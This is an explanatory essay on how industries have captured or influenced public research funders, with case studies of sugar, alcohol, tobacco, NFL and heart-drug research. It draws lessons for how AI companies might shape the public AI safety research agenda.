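# How industry capture of public research funding could shape the AI safety agenda

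## Public research funding and what it means to capture it

Public research funding is money that governments pay to researchers, mostly at universities, for work that should benefit the public. Much of it passes through agencies that award competitive grants, such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) in the United States and UK Research and Innovation in Britain. No agency can pay for every good proposal, so its choices help set a field's research agenda, the questions that researchers study. An industry captures a public body when its efforts lead that body to serve the industry's interest instead of the public's. Scholars developed the idea to explain the behaviour of regulators, but it applies equally to agencies that fund research. Capture matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build AI systems also pay for research on those systems, advise governments about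 them and control access to them.

### The stages of a public grant

Legislators and ministers set the budget and broad aims for public research before any scientist applies for money. The funding agency's leaders then turn these aims into programmes, usually with help from advisory committees. A company has most to gain from influencing this stage, because a subject that never becomes a priority never reaches the later ones. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 publications on how eight industries, from tobacco to gambling, tried to influence science. It lists shaping outside bodies' research priorities as a separate tactic, as when the sugar industry gained access to an expert panel of the US National Institute of Dental Research. Because the review covers only works about corporate influence, it shows which tactics companies use but cannot show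 how often public funders resist them.

Agency staff then write the call for proposals, the document that sets out what research a funder will pay for and on what terms. In a joint programme, companies or other donors provide part of the money and may help draft the call. NSF may return a proposal without review if it departs from the call, and a call can add its own criteria to the two that NSF applies everywhere, intellectual merit and broader impacts. A company that gets a narrow phrase into the call can therefore exclude whole lines of research without seeing a proposal. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, count targeted funding calls among the early points at which an industry can steer research.

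Once proposals arrive, an NSF programme officer, a scientist or engineer on the agency's staff, picks experts to review them and checks those experts for conflicts of interest, meaning financial or personal ties that could sway their judgement. In a staff memorandum of 1 December 2025, NSF (2025) cut the normal minimum from three reviews to two, and let a staff member's review replace one of the two in the rare cases where the search for outside reviewers fails. It attributed the changes to a smaller workforce and the backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. A company would gain from reviewers who share its view of which work is important, and each reviewer has more influence when there are only two.

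Reviewers advise the officials who decide which proposals to fund. The programme officer weighs the reviews against the needs of the whole portfolio, including its variety of approaches, level of risk and support for new fields, and then makes a recommendation. A division director normally gives the final scientific approval, and only a grants officer can commit the money. A proposal can therefore get top marks from every reviewer and still be rejected. The 2025 memorandum also retains a political check. Conference grants of up to $200,000 no longer need outside review, but NSF's Chief Science Officer must still confirm in writing that they fit a presidential order on grant oversight. Because a few officials have so much discretion, a company does not need to win over the reviewers if it can persuade an official that industry already has a subject covered.

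Some joint programmes have a review firewall, a rule that keeps a paying company out of choosing the winning proposals. The rule protects the selection of reviewers and the award, but not the priorities or the call for proposals, which the funder settles earlier.

The winners and the agency next agree on conditions, such as reporting duties and the ownership of results. A company that contributes money, data or software may negotiate its own terms, which can let it see findings early or control what the researchers can measure. Heiss and Freiling point out that social media platforms can define a concept in their own way and share only the data that match that definition.

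Publication is the last stage, and researchers and journal editors normally decide what to publish. Companies can take that decision away from them through contracts and threats. Legg and colleagues cite gambling companies that made scientists sign away their right to publish, and drug companies that threatened to sue researchers over unfavourable results. A public funder can prevent such contracts by making freedom to publish a condition of the grant.

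### Capture and how to test for it

The modern theory of regulatory capture began with the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation and has it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Only the state can compel people to pay and obey, so its favours are worth pursuing, and a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of voters who each lose a little. Stigler thought cash was often the least useful favour because rivals soon arrive to share it. For example, he expected the leading American universities to end up with much smaller shares of research money because they had found no way to keep other claimants out. The same reasoning suggests that a company has less to gain from winning a public grant than from influencing which questions the grants pay for.

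Stigler's evidence for his theory was thin. He found that American states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways had secured tight weight limits where trucks competed with them on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the same pattern would appear without any lobbying, because in sparsely populated states goods travel further by rail and heavy trucks endanger fewer people. They also note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it made the phrase famous.

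Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture in a way meant to stop people from inferring it from an industry's benefit or motive alone. They count regulation as captured only if it is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An industry can also benefit from coincidence, error or sound policy. To show why motive is not enough, they give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president to leave the new railway commission alone because it would come to share the railways' view. Scholars quoted the letter for decades as evidence of capture, though it records only what one interested observer predicted.

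Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the value of a policy but the public is still better off with the policy than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better if the government abolished the policy or replaced it outright. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put this into symbols. Let B be a policy's benefits, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the policy worth having. Capture is strong when

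B − K − C < η

and weak when the left-hand side stays at or above η. Suppose that a research programme yields benefits worth 100 and costs 60, and set η at zero. If capture destroys 15 of the benefit, the public still gains 25 and the capture is weak. If it destroys 50, the public loses 10 and the capture is strong. Nobody can price research this exactly, but the distinction affects the remedy, because a weakly captured programme is worth repairing. It also allows for an odd case: a programme that runs entirely to an industry's liking is only weakly captured if the public still comes out ahead.

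Carpenter and Moss set three standards for proving capture, which apply to a research funder with little change. Splitting the last standard in two gives a test with four questions.

1. What was the funder supposed to do? The answer has to be definite enough for someone to dispute it. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, an online publication on markets and regulation, that one can read the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed. For a funder, the founding law and published mission would serve.
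2. Did its priorities, calls or awards repeatedly move away from that purpose and toward what the industry wanted?
3. Did companies knowingly push for the move? Letters, minutes, contract terms and testimony can show this.
4. Was the push strong enough to account plausibly for an appreciable part of the move?

A case counts as proven capture only if it meets all four criteria. If the funder made a change but nobody can show that a company pressed for it, influence remains possible. If a company pressed for a change and the funder did not make it, the company's attempt at influence failed.

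This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are more common. For example, a close study in the same volume found essentially no evidence that pressure from established broadcasters led the US Federal Radio Commission to refuse to widen the broadcast band in 1927, as scholars had believed for years. It also found that listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision. Another contributor, Nolan McCarty, shows that in a technically complex field honest officials may rely on companies for information and so appear captured when they are not. That could easily happen in AI. However, Heiss and Freiling observe that outsiders cannot see the private conversations in which companies and researchers agree on a project, so a failure to find proof of capture is weak evidence that none occurred. Officials can also stay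 honest while the academics who advise them do not, which Moss and Carpenter call indirect capture.

### Agenda bias and outcome bias

A sponsor can affect research in two ways, both of which appear in obesity research. Outcome bias is a sponsor's influence on the answers that studies report. Heiss and Freiling cite a comparison of studies on whether sugary drinks contribute to overweight and type 2 diabetes, in which most of the industry-sponsored studies reported no effect, while nearly all the independent ones found a link. Agenda bias is a sponsor's influence on which questions researchers ask. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that, of the food industry-sponsored projects Alice Fabbri and colleagues examined, 40% dealt with lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10% with highly processed food. Even if all the exercise studies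 were correct, the public would learn much more about exercise than about food.

Good peer review can catch outcome bias because the evidence is in the paper. A reviewer can ask why a trial compared a new drug with a placebo and not with its best competitor, or notice that the conclusions go further than the data. Agenda bias is not visible in any single paper. Reviewers judge only the proposals they receive, so they cannot consider one that a scientist never wrote because no funding call invited it. Legg and colleagues found all eight industries funding "safe" research, which may be methodologically sound but whose subject ensures that it cannot hurt the sponsor. Pre-registration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, does not catch agenda bias either, because it fixes the plan for a study only after someone has chosen the question.

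Peer review does not fully correct outcome bias either. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* notes that industry sponsorship is associated with favourable results even among studies of equal methodological quality. This is partly because sponsors can withhold studies with unfavourable results, which reviewers then never see.

The evidence for agenda bias is suggestive but less settled. University of Sydney (2018) researchers reviewed 36 articles on corporate influence over research agendas, and 19 showed that industry tends to favour questions about products and activities it can sell. This finding concerns companies' preferences more than public agencies. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* describes studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether industry ties have skewed universities' research agendas. Many of those studies relied on surveys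 and interviews, but researchers may not know why some subjects get funding and others don't.

### AI safety and its funders

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. A large part is alignment research, which tries to make systems do what people intend and remain under human oversight. Other researchers study deployment-stage risk, meaning harm that appears once a product is in use, such as manipulation, emotional dependence or biased decisions about loans and jobs. The field also includes values questions about what AI systems should do, for whom, and who decides. Governments, AI companies and philanthropies all fund this work, but companies have more to gain from some of it than from the rest. Alignment research may give a company a more reliable product to sell, whereas a study of dependence on chatbots may give a regulator grounds to restrict one. Selective industry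 influence over public money could therefore leave some safety questions well funded and others neglected.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about industry influence on American AI policy. Ten named academic capture, in which companies influence academics who may then influence policymakers, for example by directing research agendas or promoting particular researchers. More named agenda-setting in policy debates (15) and direct advocacy (13). The study recorded opinions and did not measure the effects of industry influence, and the sample included people whose work gives them reasons to worry about industry. Wei and colleagues stress that some company participation is desirable because governments need companies' technical knowledge.

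*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, provides a broader catalogue. It sorts corporate capture into 27 patterns, including lobbying, the hiring of former officials, and the sponsorship of research and education. The researchers found 249 instances in 100 news articles, but the totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Pairs of annotators working separately chose exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and settled the rest by discussion. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and interpretive, and caution that it does not quantify how much capture occurs or establish what causes it.

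## How companies influenced public health research programmes

The best evidence on whether companies can change what a public funder studies comes from public health, where archives, freedom-of-information requests and official inquiries have made private correspondence public. The two fullest records concern the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. In 1969 a sugar trade body gave NIH's dental institute a report that became the basis of a call for proposals on tooth decay. In the 2010s officials at NIH's alcohol institute tried to persuade drinks companies to pay for a trial of moderate drinking.

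### Sugar and the plan to eradicate tooth decay

The sugar industry decided how to respond to tooth decay well before the US government planned a research programme on it. In its annual report for 1950, the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, acknowledged evidence that sugar was partly to blame and said it aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) reconstructs what the foundation did next, mainly from 319 documents in the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist on its scientific advisory board.

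In June 1966 President Lyndon Johnson asked the directors of NIH's institutes to set out their priorities. Seymour Kreshover, who ran the National Institute of Dental Research, replied that a decade of faster research could virtually eradicate dental caries (tooth decay). He based his plan on the work of institute scientists Robert Fitzgerald and Paul Keyes, who had identified the bacterium *Streptococcus mutans* as a major cause of decay. The bacterium turns sucrose, or table sugar, into sticky substances called dextrans that help it cling to the tooth, so sucrose seemed more harmful to teeth than other sugars.

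In October 1967, the institute's advisory council picked three areas of research: making the bacteria less harmful, delivering fluoride, and modifying diet. Dietary research worried the sugar industry most. Robert Stephan, another institute scientist, had begun work on an animal test that could compare how much tooth decay everyday foods cause, and foods containing sucrose were likely to rank near the top.

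From 1967 the foundation helped fund Project 269, in which Bertram Cohen of the Royal College of Surgeons of England tried to develop an enzyme that would break up dextrans and a vaccine against tooth decay. Either would have let people keep eating sugar. The foundation gave only $12,000 between 1967 and 1970, while the project's budget was $120,000 a year, mostly from chocolate and confectionery makers. The dental institute had already tried both ideas. The enzyme had shown some promise in rodents, but the vaccine had failed in hamsters, and by 1962 the institute's scientists were suggesting that other measures would be needed.

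In July 1968 Philip Ross, who had been chief of a research grants section at the dental institute and NIH until 1965, became the foundation's president. That summer the foundation, by then called the International Sugar Research Foundation, moved its headquarters from New York to Bethesda, Maryland, near NIH. Kreshover had just announced a Caries Task Force to plan the new programme, with a steering committee to choose its research priorities.

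During 1969 the foundation ran its own review of the science alongside the committee's. Its first outside speaker, G. Neil Jenkins, a professor at Newcastle's dental school, doubted that either the enzyme or the vaccine would work. He thought fluoridation was the only well-established method that did not depend on patients' cooperation. In September Richard Greulich, who directed the institute's in-house science, previewed the government's thinking at a foundation symposium. He agreed that eliminating sucrose would eliminate the problem, but said this was "not practical as a public health measure".

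The steering committee met in October to discuss priorities. That month Ross also convened a panel on the same subject, and eight of the committee's nine members sat on it, including Kreshover and the task force's chairman, Henry Scherp. The ninth, Fitzgerald, whose research had singled out sucrose, was absent, and the published record gives no reason. The panel recommended a study of how much decay different carbohydrate foods cause. Foundation staff noted this recommendation in their summary of the meeting but left it out of their final list of major approaches.

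Late in 1969 the foundation sent the task force a staff report, *Dental Caries Research—1969*, which accepted that sugar causes decay, played down the feasibility of eating less of it, and promoted the enzyme and the vaccine. The report also covered food additives, protective sealants and fluoride. President Richard Nixon endorsed the National Caries Program in February 1970, and the foundation told its scientific advisers that the link between sugar and decay "may become a purely academic issue within the foreseeable future".

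The task force did not hold its conference on food until March 1970. Basil Bibby, a member of the steering committee, reviewed 12 methods of measuring how much tooth decay a food causes and argued that a quick test would make it possible to warn parents about the worst snacks. Participants disagreed about which method was best, but nobody argued against developing a standard one. The institute's call for proposals, published in early 1971, contained nothing about such a test. The call drew 112 proposals, led to 17 contracts worth $3 million and set the institute's priorities for years.

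Kearns and colleagues compared the industry foundation's report with the call line by line and found that the institute had used 78% of the report. Of the call's 274 lines on research priorities, 110 (40%) repeated or closely paraphrased the report. Only about a third of those 110 lines, or roughly 14% of the 274, were word-for-word copies. The researchers counted a line as a paraphrase if it had some identical words and the same overall meaning. That is a generous definition, since two technical documents on the same subject would probably share some wording anyway.

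Most of the favoured research did not produce effective ways to prevent tooth decay. By 1976, trials of enzyme mouth rinses in people had failed to reproduce the results seen in animals. By 1977, the programme's researchers had found that replacing sucrose with a mixture of glucose and fructose would do little to reduce decay, and by 1978 the institute had stopped its trials of phosphate additives because they did not work. Sealants and fluoride applied to the teeth were much more successful. A 1980 survey found that decay in children had fallen by more than 30% since the early 1970s, but 64% of children still had some, so decay was far from eradicated.

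In 1990, Bibby recalled that the institute had approved only "one or two small research grants" on decay-causing foods, compared with hundreds of generous awards for work that seemed more scientific. Because the institute was the main source of money for dental research, no American group could afford to study the subject properly. The institute began to develop a standard animal test for such foods only in 1977, and a dental association's foundation paid for most of the work. In the following years, federal agencies proposed limits on advertising decay-causing foods to children and a ban on selling them in schools. Lobbying was a major reason these proposals failed, and the lack of an agreed test was another.

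### Whether the industry changed the agenda or shared it

The foundation clearly worked hard to steer research away from eating less sugar, but it is much less clear whether it changed what the institute did. Greulich dismissed sugar restriction a month before the foundation's panel met and before anyone at the institute had seen the foundation's report. The steering committee's priorities from October 1969 also closely match the 1971 call. The foundation wrote its report after meeting with eight members of that committee, so some of what the institute later copied from the report may have come from the institute's own advisers.

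This timing does not rule out industry influence, because the industry's contacts with the institute began before Greulich's speech. Ross had inside knowledge of NIH and had been arranging meetings with the dental institute since 1968. Kearns and colleagues concede that it is not clear why the institute considered sugar restriction impractical. The Food and Drug Administration soon took a different view, judging that Americans were eating enough sucrose in 1976 to harm their teeth.

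The food test is the best candidate for a change that the foundation brought about. The institute's advisory council had made diet a priority, one of the institute's own scientists had started the work, the foundation's panel had recommended it, and nobody at the March conference had opposed it. The test was then dropped from the plan, as the foundation wanted, but no letter or minute shows who dropped it or why. Experts had not agreed on a method, and Bibby's complaint suggests another explanation, that the institute preferred fashionable laboratory science to the routine testing of snacks.

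More documents could settle the matter either way. Adams's papers cover one trade association, although confectioners, drug companies and makers of food additives also had an interest in the programme, and Kearns and colleagues could not interview the main participants. The available evidence proves that the industry influenced the wording of the call and makes it plausible that it influenced the omission. It does not prove capture, which also requires that industry pressure account for an appreciable part of the change. A shared agenda still did harm, because officials who already thought sugar restriction hopeless spent two days discussing research priorities with an industry that agreed with them, without the committee member most likely to object.

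The tobacco industry influenced a programme of the same period more blatantly. The National Cancer Institute wanted to develop a less hazardous cigarette and invited tobacco companies to join its planning committee, the Tobacco Working Group. This was sensible, since the companies knew the product and would have to make any safer version. The companies used their seats to oppose projects that threatened them, such as programmes to help people stop smoking, and withheld what they knew about the biological effects of smoke. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major cigarette companies had conspired to defraud the public, and her ruling cited their use of the group to block effective tobacco control.

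### The alcohol trial that NIH stopped

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a little alcohol protects the heart. Many older studies found that moderate drinkers had less heart disease than people who did not drink, but some counted former drinkers, who may have stopped because of illness, as abstainers. Studies that correct this error find less benefit or none, as do studies that use inherited differences in how people respond to alcohol as a natural experiment. A randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to drink or abstain, would avoid some of these problems.

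NIH's National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism planned the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health (MACH) trial, which would assign 7,800 people to have either one drink a day or none and count new cases of cardiovascular disease and diabetes. The institute expected to contribute $20 million over ten years, and private donors had provided $67.7 million, according to an NIH statement that the trade magazine Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology reprinted as *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018). McManus (2018), *Range of Issues Considered at 116th ACD Meeting*, in NIH's newsletter, gives the same total of about $88 million. Press reports usually put the cost at $100 million and the industry's share at two thirds, but on NIH's figures the companies were paying about 77%.

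The donors were Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. According to Healio (2018), Anheuser-Busch InBev was a funder only until 9 June 2018, days before NIH ended the trial. The companies' money went through the Foundation for the NIH, a separate charity that raises private funds for the agency's research. The title page of the trial's June 2017 protocol, *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mukamal, 2017), lists only the alcohol institute as funder, not the companies or the foundation, and so did the trial's entry in the public register of clinical trials.

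#### How officials sought the money

NIH forbids its staff to solicit gifts, and the officials involved knew this. *Outrage of the Month* (Carome, 2018), a column for the consumer group Public Citizen, quotes an email in which one of them worried that presenting anything to industry directly could count as solicitation, "which we absolutely cannot do". They went ahead anyway. In 2013 two university researchers approached Diageo, which brought in two trade associations for spirits makers. Other producers joined through the International Center for Alcohol Policies, which alcohol companies sponsored. Institute officials, researchers and executives then discussed the trial in calls, emails and meetings, some over drinks and meals.

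Researchers presented an NIH trial of moderate drinking, which institute staff at first wanted to call "Cheers", to industry executives as good for business. In 2014 they told executives that it was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe", according to Begley and Joseph (2018), *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*. They added that only evidence of this quality could justify recommending alcohol as part of a healthy diet. WRAL, a North Carolina broadcaster, reported that an industry representative asked on a call whether another health agency might take up the idea and "go a different way with it". Kenneth Mukamal, who later led the trial, answered that groups with very different motives had been in touch, for example to study alcohol and breast cancer.

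Senior officials hid their contacts with the alcohol industry from colleagues. In February 2014 a wine industry blog reported that the NIH foundation was seeking industry money for an alcohol study, and a senior institute staff member whose division would normally have handled such a trial asked what was going on. The inquiry report, quoted in MDedge's *NIH cans study that relied on millions in funding from alcohol companies*, shows that the institute's leaders agreed to hold off answering him, while acknowledging that "we can't keep him totally in the dark". In 2017 Mukamal told *The New York Times* that the planners had had no contact with anyone in the alcohol industry, but the emails show that they had.

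The contacts also affected the call for proposals. NIH's own report (2018) found that staff had consulted two or three scientists extensively about the call's structure and content while writing it, and that the same scientists went on to lead the trial. Staff never presented the call at an open session of the institute's advisory council, where rivals could have learned of it. The inquiry concluded that the officials had in effect steered the money to an investigator they had already chosen, even though the competition was formally open.

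#### How the design favoured a benefit

NIH commissioned additional reviewers, who found that the trial had too few participants and too short a follow-up to detect a meaningful effect on cancer. Many cancers take a long time to develop, so a trial can end before alcohol's effect on them appears, whereas an effect on heart attacks may appear sooner. The main measure of success combined several cardiovascular outcomes but left out heart failure. The inquiry concluded that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms". The trial could therefore have misled the public even if the investigators had collected and analysed every result honestly.

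Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, analysed the emails that NIH released with the inquiry report. They found that companies raised 14 kinds of design issue, including whether breast cancer would be a secondary outcome, whether to exclude women with a family history of it, how the investigators would communicate negative results, and whether the trial would have sites in countries that mattered to a particular company. One executive asked if a narrower age range would be worthwhile. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and executives "coproduced" a biased design, but they do not trace any feature of the final protocol to a particular company's request. They have stronger evidence that officials accepted that the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money,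 so officials and researchers had to design a trial that alcohol companies would want to fund.

#### The inquiry and its limits

*The New York Times* exposed the fundraising in March 2018. NIH suspended enrolment on 10 May, when 105 people had joined. In June, a working group of the NIH director's advisory committee recommended ending the trial because of the early contacts with industry, the irregularities in the call and the weaknesses of the design. Francis Collins, the NIH director, agreed at once. A separate internal review found that a small number of employees had broken the rules on soliciting gifts and on fair competition, but it cleared the NIH foundation, which had become involved only later. By then the trial had cost nearly $16 million.

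Carome objected that NIH had investigated itself. Collins had chosen the members of the working group and made his deputy its chair, and the office that conducted the internal review reported to him. Carome wanted the health department's inspector general to find out whether anyone in Collins's office had known about the fundraising. The researchers stood by the scientific integrity of their decisions.

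In this affair the officials and researchers pursued the industry, and the companies then bargained with them, whereas in the usual picture of capture an industry pursues an agency. The affair also involved only one trial. The working group checked whether the institute's other spending had shifted and noticed a fall in some kinds of research relevant to alcohol policy, but judged that portfolios often change over time. Mitchell and colleagues thought this conclusion needed further investigation. According to a summary by Movendi International, which campaigns against the alcohol industry, a later study of correspondence between the institute's leaders and the industry found that the leaders had kept up their contacts with companies and had sometimes criticised public health researchers to them. The study left open how far commercial interests had shaped alcohol research and called for more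 work on the question.

#### What NIH changed

NIH reported back to its advisory committee in December 2018. It had already drafted new forms and criteria for vetting partnerships that involve private donors, and it set out standards for its institutes to adopt:

- **Donors.** Staff who propose a partnership must give details of their earlier contacts with possible donors, including how often they met. NIH will also keep a central record of partnerships that an institute declines for reasons such as reputation, so that a donor cannot simply try the institute next door.
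- **Calls for proposals.** Institutes must present the idea for a call at an open meeting of outside advisers. Scientists who might apply should not help to write it.
- **Workshops.** When a workshop is meant to inform a call, the institute must at least publish the participants, slides and a summary, within six weeks of the meeting or 30 days before the call appears.
- **Staff contacts.** Programme officers should promote scientific needs and not particular scientists.
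- **Trial design.** NIH must make the final decisions about design and data analysis.

These measures deal well with favouritism and secrecy in a funding call, but less well with the problem of who pays. The officials broke an existing ban on soliciting gifts, so a form for reporting contacts relies on the honesty of the staff most likely to hide them. The new criteria still allow a company to fund research on its own product, and an institute can go ahead despite a real or perceived conflict of interest if it proposes "adequate management" of it. The measures also don't help with subjects that no company wants to fund.

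Ending the trial also left its question unanswered. As *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events* describes, official advice continued to conflict. In 2025 the US Surgeon General warned that even low levels of drinking raise the risk of seven cancers, while the National Academies reported lower overall mortality among moderate drinkers. Public funders can take on the question without the industry's money. The European Research Council is now paying for a trial in Spain with more than 10,000 drinkers. According to *Three decades of the Mediterranean diet pyramid*, it will compare advice to abstain with advice to drink moderately over four years.

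Publicly funded research can also face accusations of bias. Fortune (2026) reported that the alcohol industry launched campaigns to discredit a US government study of alcohol and health after the researchers released a draft in 2025. The House Oversight Committee (2026) alleged "strong bias" in the study's review panel, citing its members' backgrounds and how they worked. Scientists committed to reducing drinking can also have interests that deserve scrutiny, but the industry has a direct financial stake in discrediting them.

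### Football and European medicines

The National Football League (NFL) tried to influence who received grants, a later stage of funding. It had agreed to give $30 million to the NIH foundation for research on brain injury. Late in 2015 the ESPN programme *Outside the Lines* reported that the league had balked at paying for a major study because its lead researcher, Robert Stern of Boston University, had criticised the league's handling of concussion. A league spokesman called the story inaccurate, according to *Congressional reps* (2016), from Rep. DeGette's office.

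Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded in *Democratic Committee Investigation Finds NFL Improperly Attempted to Influence NIH* (2016) that the league had improperly tried to influence the review of applications. They also found that NIH had protected the integrity of its review but that the NIH foundation had not done its job as intermediary. The safeguards on review therefore worked, but they could not make the league pay, so NIH funded Stern's study with public money that it could otherwise have spent on something else.

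A company's refusal to take part matters more when a whole programme depends on its contribution. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, launched in 2008, was a joint programme of the European Union and the European drug industry's trade federation. The EU paid universities and small firms, while large drug companies contributed staff time, materials and data. The European Commission and the federation shared control of the governing board. In 2020 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that the companies had not taken up a 2017 Commission proposal for work on epidemic preparedness, which was meant to get vaccines for dangerous pathogens further along before an outbreak.

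The Initiative replied that infectious diseases and vaccines had been priorities from the start, and cited a project on diseases that spread from animals to people. Both the reply and the criticism could be true, because a programme can do a lot of research on infections and still turn down a useful proposal about epidemics. The companies' refusal does not prove capture, since the Commission could still pay for the work through its other research programmes. But the Initiative's design gave companies something close to a veto over topics that relied on their contributions, and therefore a say in how the EU spent its half of the money.

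### What carries over to AI

In these cases, companies had more success influencing which questions were studied and how they were framed than influencing the review of proposals. The sugar foundation never needed to influence a reviewer, and the alcohol companies were discussing the trial's outcome measures before NIH had invited anyone to apply. The NFL objected to a researcher after the reviewers had finished their work, and its objection failed. Outsiders also tend to learn about industry influence late. Kearns found the sugar documents in 2010, about four decades after the call, and the alcohol trial was already enrolling patients when journalists obtained the emails. Any similar documents about AI research funding may not surface for years.

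Companies in these cases also had little trouble finding officials who agreed with them or needed their help. Dental officials thought people would never give up sugar, cancer officials needed the tobacco companies' knowledge, and alcohol officials needed money. Public funders of AI research could easily end up in a similar position, because AI companies have plenty of money and knowledge.

Several leading AI companies publicly warn that their own technology could be extremely dangerous, whereas no sugar or alcohol executive in these records made a comparable public warning. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such statements can work against a company's interests because they give governments a reason to regulate it. They also make it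 harder to argue that AI companies want to suppress all research into the harms of their products.

The sugar case shows that a company can admit a danger and still bias the research agenda. The foundation told the dental institute in writing that sugar causes decay, but it promoted remedies that would let people eat as much sugar as before. An AI company might likewise favour alignment research over studies of whether some products should be on the market at all. Alignment research may still be necessary whatever restrictions governments adopt, just as fluoride would have been worth funding even if Americans had cut down on sugar. The dental institute's mistake was to neglect research on food, and a public funder of AI safety could make the same mistake even if every project it funded was worthwhile.

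## How selective funding changes what a field studies

A company can change what a field studies by funding researchers whose work already suits it, without lobbying a public funder or interfering in the research. With more money, those researchers run more studies, publish more and train more students, so their kind of work takes up more of the field. This selection effect can occur even if nobody takes a bribe, changes their mind or falsifies a result.

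### How a weak test of heart drugs became standard

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes such a shift in research on drugs for arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown suggested that suppressing arrhythmias could prevent heart attacks, but he warned that the drugs sometimes made an arrhythmia worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether it prevented deaths. Other researchers, notably Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle, judged a drug by whether it suppressed the arrhythmia. They could show suppression in days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and cost far more.

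Drug companies preferred the quick test and sought out Morganroth and Winkle as partners. When manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure whether the drugs prevented cardiac deaths, and another argued that research should not use Lown's system for grading patients' risk. Researchers with other views attended but did not present. During the 1980s, suppression of arrhythmia became the default measure, even among researchers without company funding.

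The companies shaped the research by choosing whom to fund, without needing to silence anyone. When Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers whose views stayed favourable to industry kept their funding, published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs did not prevent heart attacks and sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

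Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry, and many company-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that companies paid these researchers because of views they already held.

### Holman and Bruner's model

A sceptic could reply that the money must have swayed the researchers at least unconsciously. Holman and Bruner therefore built a computer simulation in which money cannot affect anyone's judgement. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which scientists learn from their own experiments and from each other's. In the new version, 20 scientists compare a drug with no treatment. The drug is slightly harmful: patients do well 50% of the time without it and 45% of the time with it. Each round goes as follows:

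1. Each scientist tries whichever option they currently think is better. Some can run more trials than others, between 50 and 100 a round.
2. Each scientist counts successes by their own method. The methods differ at random, so some make the drug look better than it is and some make it look worse.
3. Everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They use their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
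4. The company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method gives the drug a success rate more than three percentage points above the true one, which here means above 48%.
5. There is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves. A newcomer with random beliefs takes the place and copies the method of an existing scientist, most probably a productive one.

If scientist *k* runs E<sub>k</sub> trials a round, the chance that the newcomer copies *k*'s method is

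E<sub>k</sub> ÷ (total trials run by all the scientists the newcomer could copy)

A scientist who can run 75 trials and gets company money for another 100 is 2.3 times as likely to pass their method on as an equally able colleague without the money. The extra trials also give colleagues more evidence of the kind the company likes.

Even without a company, the community was less likely to settle on the right answer when its methods varied more. Even small amounts of company money made this considerably worse, and larger amounts did more damage. The company had no such effect when all the scientists used the same method, because it had no methods to choose between. The bias therefore depends on three conditions: scientists use different methods, science rewards productive scientists, and a company can choose whom to fund.

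Holman and Bruner then added a public funder, which they called the "NSF", and gave it a choice of two policies. The first was to fund anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round, whoever had paid for them. The second used the same threshold but didn't count trials the company had paid for. A scientist who could run 60 trials alone and 20 more with company money would qualify only under the first. That policy made the community less accurate, because public money went disproportionately to scientists the company had already chosen, while the second made it much more accurate. Something like the first policy may have been in place in the heart-drug case, where many company-funded researchers also held NIH grants.

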